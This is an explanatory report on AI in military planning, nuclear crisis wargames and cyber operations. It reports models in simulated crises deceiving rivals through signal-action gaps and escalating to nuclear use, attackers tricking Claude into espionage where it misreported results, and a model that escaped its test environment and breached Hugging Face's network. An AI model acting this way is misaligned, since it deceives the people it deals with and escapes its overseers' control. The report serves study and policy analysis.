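A small state with very few trained staff officers may gain more from a model that drafts plans and orders than a great power that already has thousands. Armed groups can download open-weight models, which no company can then withdraw or monitor. Their operations may also involve fewer steps. If each step has a 0.98 probability of success, a ten-step raid has an 82% chance of going entirely to plan, compared with 36% for the 50-step operation.

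A large advantage in computing power lets a state plan only a little further ahead by brute force. If a planner considers just ten promising options at each decision, looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much calculation. A state with 100 times its rival's computing power could therefore look only two moves further, although it could also run better models and more detailed simulations.

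WARBENCH gives some reason to doubt that weaker forces will benefit equally. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for tactical quality when the sides were fairly evenly matched and 0.76 when one outnumbered or outclassed the other by more than three to one. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.88 to 0.60. In the lopsided cases, models often recommended early withdrawal or attacks that had no chance of success. Phi-3 Mini, which runs on a laptop, scored 0.13 in these cases. A group that depended on such a model in early 2026 would have received mostly bad advice, though newer small models may be better.

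Great powers also have satellites, secure networks, tested simulators and enough forces to carry out a complicated plan. The best tool in DASH 3 needed carefully prepared data, which many armed groups couldn't supply. A small state with competent officers and good local intelligence seems more likely to benefit, particularly if it is defending familiar ground. Nobody has published a trial measuring how much a current reasoning model helps the military staff of such a state.

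## Simulating crises and advising leaders

The planning tools in the US Air Force's experiments started from a decision to use force. In a crisis, leaders still have to decide whether to threaten, strike, wait or give way. Governments prepare for such decisions with crisis games, in which people play the leaders of rival states and an umpire works out the result of each move. A reasoning model can be one of the players, which lets staff run hundreds of games instead of a handful. It can also advise real leaders on what to do.

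### What players and advisers need to get right

A simulated player is valid if it makes the choices that the person it represents would make, including mistakes. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, then withdrew them under American pressure. A good simulation of Khrushchev should sometimes take that risk, even though a good adviser should have argued against it.

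Researchers can test a simulated player by giving people and models the same game and comparing how often each picks each option. Comparing averages isn't enough, because if half of all officials would strike and half would wait, a model that always orders a blockade would look moderate but behave like none of them. Running more games doesn't solve this problem. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

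A model that advises leaders has to help them decide better than they would alone, and its advice shouldn't change when someone merely repeats the question. It doesn't have to resemble any person. Researchers could test whether it improves decisions by giving a model to some groups of officials and not to others, then having independent judges compare the groups' decisions. The studies below didn't do this, and most of them put models in the role of leader or asked for a single recommendation.

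### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most detailed study of models as players is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

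Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but the software assigned each one a hidden number: 0 for a return to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side whose option had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

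A turn late in one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows the procedure. The scenario had a 20-turn limit and told both sides that defeat would mean the end of their government. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). Turn 19 then went as follows:

1. **Reflection.** Each model assessed the situation, its own judgment and its rival's credibility. Gemini noted GPT-5.2's pattern of "say-do" gaps.
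2. **Forecast.** Gemini predicted all-out conventional war (100). GPT-5.2 expected Gemini to expand its nuclear attacks.
3. **Signal.** GPT-5.2 declared that it would carry out several tactical nuclear strikes (725).
4. **Action.** It privately chose the same option, describing the strikes as limited to military targets.
5. **Resolution.** A random accident raised the action to strategic nuclear war (1,000), and Gemini lost.

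Payne measured deception by the difference between what a model announced and what it did:

gap = action − signal

In another game, Claude announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) and then threatened to destroy cities (850), a gap of 675 points. Payne counted a signal as honest if the action came within 50 points of it. By that measure, GPT-5.2's signals were honest 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%.

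These figures are weak evidence of deceit. A model that announced limited sanctions (20) and ordered artillery fire (60) would count as honest, but one that announced a limited nuclear strike and went a single step higher would not, because the steps near the top are much larger. This may partly explain why Claude appeared reliable at low levels and deceptive at high ones. Accidents can also look like deceit. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signaled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1,000. Payne presents this as a surprise that exploited the model's reputation for restraint. According to the paper's description of the procedure, a rival saw each signal only on the next turn, so a false signal could affect a model's reputation but couldn't mislead the rival about the current move.

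### Nuclear use, deadlines and accidents

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games with strategic nuclear threats (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games with strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

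At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games. But the first row probably overstates deliberate use, because it covers every option from 450 up, including two threats (850 and 950) in which nobody fires a weapon. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a strike.

No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even a symbolic concession. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but a simple explanation is that, under the game's scoring, a concession always lost more territory than standing still and never earned anything in return, such as a matching withdrawal or an ally's gratitude. The game also counted a nuclear exchange as mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic war on the same turn, so a side could win if it was the only one to attack cities that turn. A real attacker would have to expect retaliation from any missiles that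 survived.

GPT-5.2 changed the most under time pressure. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games and lost every game it played against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3% chance of all six of its wins falling in the eight deadline games. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, and in one of them each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it.

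Every action at the level of nuclear signalling (125) or above carried a 5–15% risk of an accident, which would move the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. At a 10% risk each, 20 such actions bring an 88% chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic war, on turn 4 of a game about fear of a first strike.

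### Earlier studies and simple remedies

Payne's work followed two studies from 2024 that first drew wide attention to the problem. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't trained on human feedback.

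Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Their design is the more useful one for judging simulated players because it includes people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Both studies used models that developers replaced long ago, so their results are now mostly of historical interest.

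The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, then tested recommendations on a larger scale with a foreign-policy benchmark that gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. A small Llama model recommended escalation far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and the models' recommendations were most aggressive when the country being advised was the United States or Britain. An agency that chose a model for its price or speed could therefore get one that recommends more escalation without noticing.

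Users can reduce escalation themselves, at least in some models. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training. They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. For a choice between two words, it works like this:

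odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Lowering a model's temperature makes its advice more consistent, but makes it more peaceful only if the model is already more likely to choose the peaceful option. If the odds of a model choosing "negotiate" over "attack" are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature to 0.5 squares them to 81 to 1, and the chance that it chooses "attack" falls from 10% to about 1%. If the odds are instead 3 to 2 in favour of "attack", the same change raises that chance from 60% to 69%.

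| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh risks and rewards | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter's results are too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They ran each version only ten times on one small model, and they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a government that surrendered everything would have scored well. The experiment does show that a sentence or two in the instructions can greatly change what a model recommends. An official who wants a more aggressive recommendation could presumably get one the same way.

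### Tests of newer models

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advised a named country and chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every version of each question five times and shuffled the options each time.

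Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. It also varied by country, averaging 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect states' different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias.

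For an adviser, inconsistency is the more serious problem. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an official who wants to make one has a 67% chance of getting that advice at least once in five tries. Staff could guard against this by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting every answer.

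*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much harsher test. Each advised a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and they didn't mention civilians or morality. When victory was already assured, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. Opus launched in 90% of runs when it faced certain defeat.

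When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, where words about moral cost appeared more often. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in which better reasoning also didn't prevent catastrophic choices.

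GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the recent studies, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One last move, no retaliation, told to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
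| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Recommended use in under 2% of answers |

The rates aren't directly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to escalate. Still, whether GPT-5.2 appears dovish or hawkish depends on what its users have asked it to do. None of these studies covers the latest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From games to real advice

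League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found further evidence that the rules matter. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when the researchers gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

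The researchers ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, so they can't say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the choice of moves separately, which would be an inexpensive way to settle this central question. But real governments also give their advisers goals, so escalation that appears only when a model has a goal would still be worrying.

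*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) instead proposes that models escalate because of their training data. Scholars have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they voice their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same model behaves so differently from one test to the next.

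The number of games limits what anyone can conclude about rare events. Payne describes Claude's refusal to start a strategic nuclear war as a bright line, but a model with a one-in-six chance of starting one in each game would still have about an 8% chance of playing 14 games without doing so.

The games also leave out most of domestic politics. Payne's leaders have biographies and worry about looking weak, but they face no cabinet that argues with them, no generals who question orders and no parliament that withholds money. These pressures can push a leader towards war or away from it, so adding them wouldn't necessarily make the games more peaceful. Jensen and colleagues point out that their own list of options didn't include consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information, steps a sensible adviser might recommend first.

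Human players escalate too. In 1983 an American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. League and Dawson add that games in general give people an unrealistic bias towards action. A high rate of nuclear use among AI players therefore doesn't show that they are more reckless than people. Payne would have needed human players in the same 21 games to show that.

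Researchers can also compare simulated players with history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares its models' moves with how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. But models may repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. There are also no historical records of a nuclear exchange to compare the models with.

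The evidence is strong enough to rule out trusting a model's recommendation in a nuclear crisis just because the model is capable, but too weak to show that models would make real leaders more likely to go to war. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no game run with language models should inform plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a model may both play a leader and decide what each move achieves, so the same bias can shape the choice and its simulated result.

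### Training, diplomacy and negotiation

Training requires much less of a model. A junior diplomat practising how to respond to an ultimatum only needs a simulated opponent that is coherent and challenging. It doesn't have to predict what a particular foreign minister would do, provided the trainer makes clear that the simulation is not a prediction. A model can also replay the scene ten times with a different temperament each time, which would exhaust a human role-player.

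Panda and Reddie see the most promise in using models to help the people who run games for human players. Between rounds, a small team has to turn each side's orders into a new situation, often in a hurry. A model could draft news reports and intelligence updates, prepare answers to questions the players are likely to ask, and check the story for contradictions. After the game, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' actions didn't match what they said they were doing. Staff can check all this work against the record of the game.

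A model can also suggest moves that the players haven't considered. But Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions would capture how weird people are. A team that rehearsed only against models might be unprepared for a leader who acts out of spite or exhaustion.

Negotiators could use models to look for trades that benefit both sides. Suppose two states are negotiating over a hill and an exchange of prisoners. The first assigns 75 of its 100 points to the hill and 25 to the prisoners, and the second has the opposite priorities. Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 50 points. Giving the first state the hill and the second its terms on prisoners gives each side 75. With 20 issues instead of two, people can easily miss such a bargain. However, the calculation depends on accurate information about both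 sides' priorities, and each side has reason to hide or misstate its own.

Some evidence suggests that models can handle this kind of bargaining. Payne cites a system that by 2022 had reached human level in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers on a sample of questions. On arms control, 14 of 24 responses did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing did not allow for. Neither result shows that a model improves real talks, where a careless concession in a draft could be hard to take back. Diplomats can reduce that risk by using models for preparation and having a person approve anything sent to the other side.

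### Human control of nuclear launch

All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly endorsed this principle in November 2024. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a proposal from experts in both countries to build on it. One of their concerns is that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government only minutes to judge whether the other side was responsible.

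The pledges cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not necessarily software that summarises warning data, estimates the enemy's intentions or drafts the options a president sees. Scale AI says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI shouldn't make nuclear decisions, but it built the test because models may still inform them. A president who has ten minutes to decide and has seen only a machine's summary has only very limited control. Clearer rules could require staff to show where each warning came from, confirm it through a channel that doesn't use the same model, and tell the president which options software had suggested.

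An international agreement on this might be easier to reach than one on weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear or AI issues.

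Verification would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make choices that lead to catastrophic escalation. A rule that only people may authorise and send a launch order would avoid that problem because it concerns equipment and procedures, not a model's behaviour. Inspectors would still need access to command systems, which nuclear states guard extremely closely.

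## Cyber defence and cyberattack

Claims about software are much easier to check than claims about preventing war, since no crisis game can show whether a model's advice would have prevented a real one. If a model reports that a certain input will crash a program, anyone can run the program and see. Such easy checks suit the way reasoning models learn and work, which helps explain why they have become so good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use.

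### How an agent finds a flaw

Suppose a power company's billing program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each customer's name. An agent might find a flaw in it like this:

1. **Read.** The agent goes through the code and notices the part that copies the name into memory.
2. **Guess.** Nothing there seems to check the name's length, so a very long name might spill into the neighbouring memory.
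3. **Test.** The agent runs a copy of the program with a very long name.
4. **Confirm.** The program crashes. The agent repeats the test, makes sure the crash comes from the suspected line and judges how much harm the flaw could do.

Many guesses are wrong, for example because another part of the program has already checked the length. A wrong guess uses a little inference compute, and the agent moves on to the next.

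Up to this point, the company's engineer and a foreign intruder do the same work. The engineer then adds a length check and releases the corrected program, while the intruder writes an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities and points out that an attacker needs both.

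Defenders sometimes build exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing. According to Epoch AI, the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to repair first. A provider that blocks all exploit development therefore also hinders defenders. SC Media reported that when Anthropic added new monitoring for misuse, it warned that the measures would "create friction" for legitimate research.

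### What models have found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an early public test, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. Because the organisers had planted the flaws themselves, they could count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software.

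Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in credits for securing important software.

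Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. When Anthropic published its first results, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid. If the same share of the remaining 4,450 are valid, about 4,000 real and serious flaws were still waiting for a first review, and each would then need a repair.

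Epoch AI found a similar surge in officially recorded flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Results from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, support that explanation. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

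The evidence for a jump in the ability to write exploits is stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure that ability, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Better exploits help attackers directly and defenders less directly, by reducing false alarms and helping them judge which flaws matter most.

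### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion usually requires exploiting more than one flaw. The intruder has to get in, obtain passwords or other credentials, move between machines and recover when something fails. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on both short tasks and whole attacks.

For the short tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, managed tasks of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The difference is large over a year:

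growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Doubling every 8 months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. They succeeded at nearly all the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, which makes the most recent estimates the least certain. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the figures understate what a state with a large computing budget could achieve.

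For whole attacks, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and gives the agent a goal:

| Range | Security | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | Weak, with a planted route | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, with a planted route | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

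AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the last of these results on 1 December. The institute had spent five months building and securing the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps, and expected it to stay difficult for longer. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its cyber ranges before.

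Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the important limits of this result that AISI disclosed. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, and a real team would have many chances to notice an intruder in 15 hours. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The perfect score is also a little less decisive than it looks, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about 5% of the time.

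AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level in its own risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. The Zero Energy result is evidence of the second ability.

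Models have more room to improve on tests that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol in September. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months later, so these figures may already understate what the best models can do.

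### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the country can't rely on AI companies to test their models voluntarily.

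Press accounts describe the remark as Senate testimony, but they rely on other news reports, not a transcript. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* takes it from The Economist, and TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* cites the Associated Press. All of them trace back to what Rudd told Warner, so they count as one source. Ten days after the remark, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed it.

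TechRadar adds that this was a controlled exercise, and that US officials said Mythos had quickly found flaws in the systems, not exploited them. That would make the claim much less dramatic, because many classified systems run the same commercial software, and a model could find flaws in dozens of them by examining a few programs, without entering any system. The public accounts also omit how many systems the exercise covered, whether the model had their source code and whether anyone was defending them. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so a foreign service would first need a way in, which the testers may have given the model.

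Evidence from outside the government is also a reason for caution. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, but The Decoder reported that the institute couldn't tell from its tests whether Mythos could breach a well-defended system. The claim that Mythos found serious flaws in a lot of government software within hours is credible, but no public evidence shows that an outsider could have used it to steal secrets from those systems. The NSA evidently valued the technology, though DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June.

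### Espionage with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The company said the attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work and people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers had told Claude that it was testing a client's defences. This deception worked because most steps in an attack are the same as those in a legitimate test. Claude reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

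Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a later case in which suspected Chinese government hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is an American defence contractor that sells cyber services, and it gives few details, so its account is weaker evidence than a disclosure by a victim or by the company whose model the attackers used. The report also includes a July incident in which a model left its test environment and broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face, but that was a failure of control rather than espionage.

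The small number of public cases is weak evidence of how often spies use AI. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had any record of it.

Open-weight models are now capable enough to matter in cyber operations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that an open-weight Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights five months later, in November. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models usually trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

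Commercial providers can refuse requests and monitor for suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts also make an account easier to spot, so refusals and monitoring work better together. Neither measure prevents someone from downloading a comparable model a few months later.

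### Proving that flaws are absent

A search for software flaws can't show that none are left, however many it finds. Engineers often test software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs, a method called fuzzing. But an input of just ten bytes has 256¹⁰ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every allowed input. Until recently it took too much expert work to use on most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude first had to repair flaws in some of the libraries, including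 some unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project. A small checking program confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof code.

The proofs cover compiled code, the form that a computer actually runs, so a mistake in translating the programmer's text can't undermine them. They started from 239 small programs that engineers already used for fuzzing, and show that these programs will finish without crashing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions:

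| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Every input smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| 239 test programs | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that don't cause a crash |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, and any way in which real hardware differs from the model |

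A power company that used only verified libraries could still lose control of its network if an employee gave a password to an impostor. But memory errors like the one in the billing program can let an intruder take over a machine, so ruling them out is a large gain.

Flaws can also lie in the software around a verified program. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with machine-checked proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the program itself, but they did find two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered.

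Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google verified in *AlphaProof Code* that the code of the messaging app Signal provides key guarantees of its security design, for example that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust because they define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. If those lines leave out a requirement, the checker will accept a proof that doesn't cover it.

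*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) therefore argues that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to stating what the software should do. For a library that reads image files, "never crashes" is a good start. For software that controls a power grid, engineers have to decide what counts as safe in thousands of situations, and a model can't settle that by calculation. Verification firms such as Galois, whose *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proofs over endless repairs, have a commercial interest in optimism about proofs. But the two projects show that the cost of proofs has fallen far enough for governments to ask for them in the most sensitive software.

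### Two hundred flaws and one way in

Defenders have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a network has 200 flaws, and each independently has a 2% chance of staying unrepaired:

chance that at least one is open = 1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The defenders have repaired nearly everything, yet on average four flaws are still open. They can improve their odds by repairing more reliably or by having fewer flaws to begin with:

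| Number of flaws | Chance that each stays open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 98% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |

Proofs help with the number of flaws, because they can remove a whole class of them at once.

An open flaw is also useless to an attacker who can't find or exploit it. If the attacker has a 10% chance of finding and exploiting each open flaw, the chance of at least one way in falls from 98% to 33%. If better models raise that 10% to 50%, the chance rises to 87%. So progress in writing exploits matters a lot, even if models were already good at finding flaws.

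In some respects, the calculation makes defence look harder than it is. An attacker who finds one way in often gains access to only one machine, and a security team may catch the intruder before the next step. Defenders can also scan their software before releasing it, with full access to the code and the people who wrote it. When the maintainers of a shared library fix a flaw, every user can install the fix. Epoch AI cites a claim by Palo Alto Networks that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. AI can also help stop attacks in progress. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

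Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how quickly each side acts. Suppose a hospital installs software patches 30 days after they are published. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. If they need 20 days to write an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts that to one day and the hospital still takes 30, it is exposed for 29 days.

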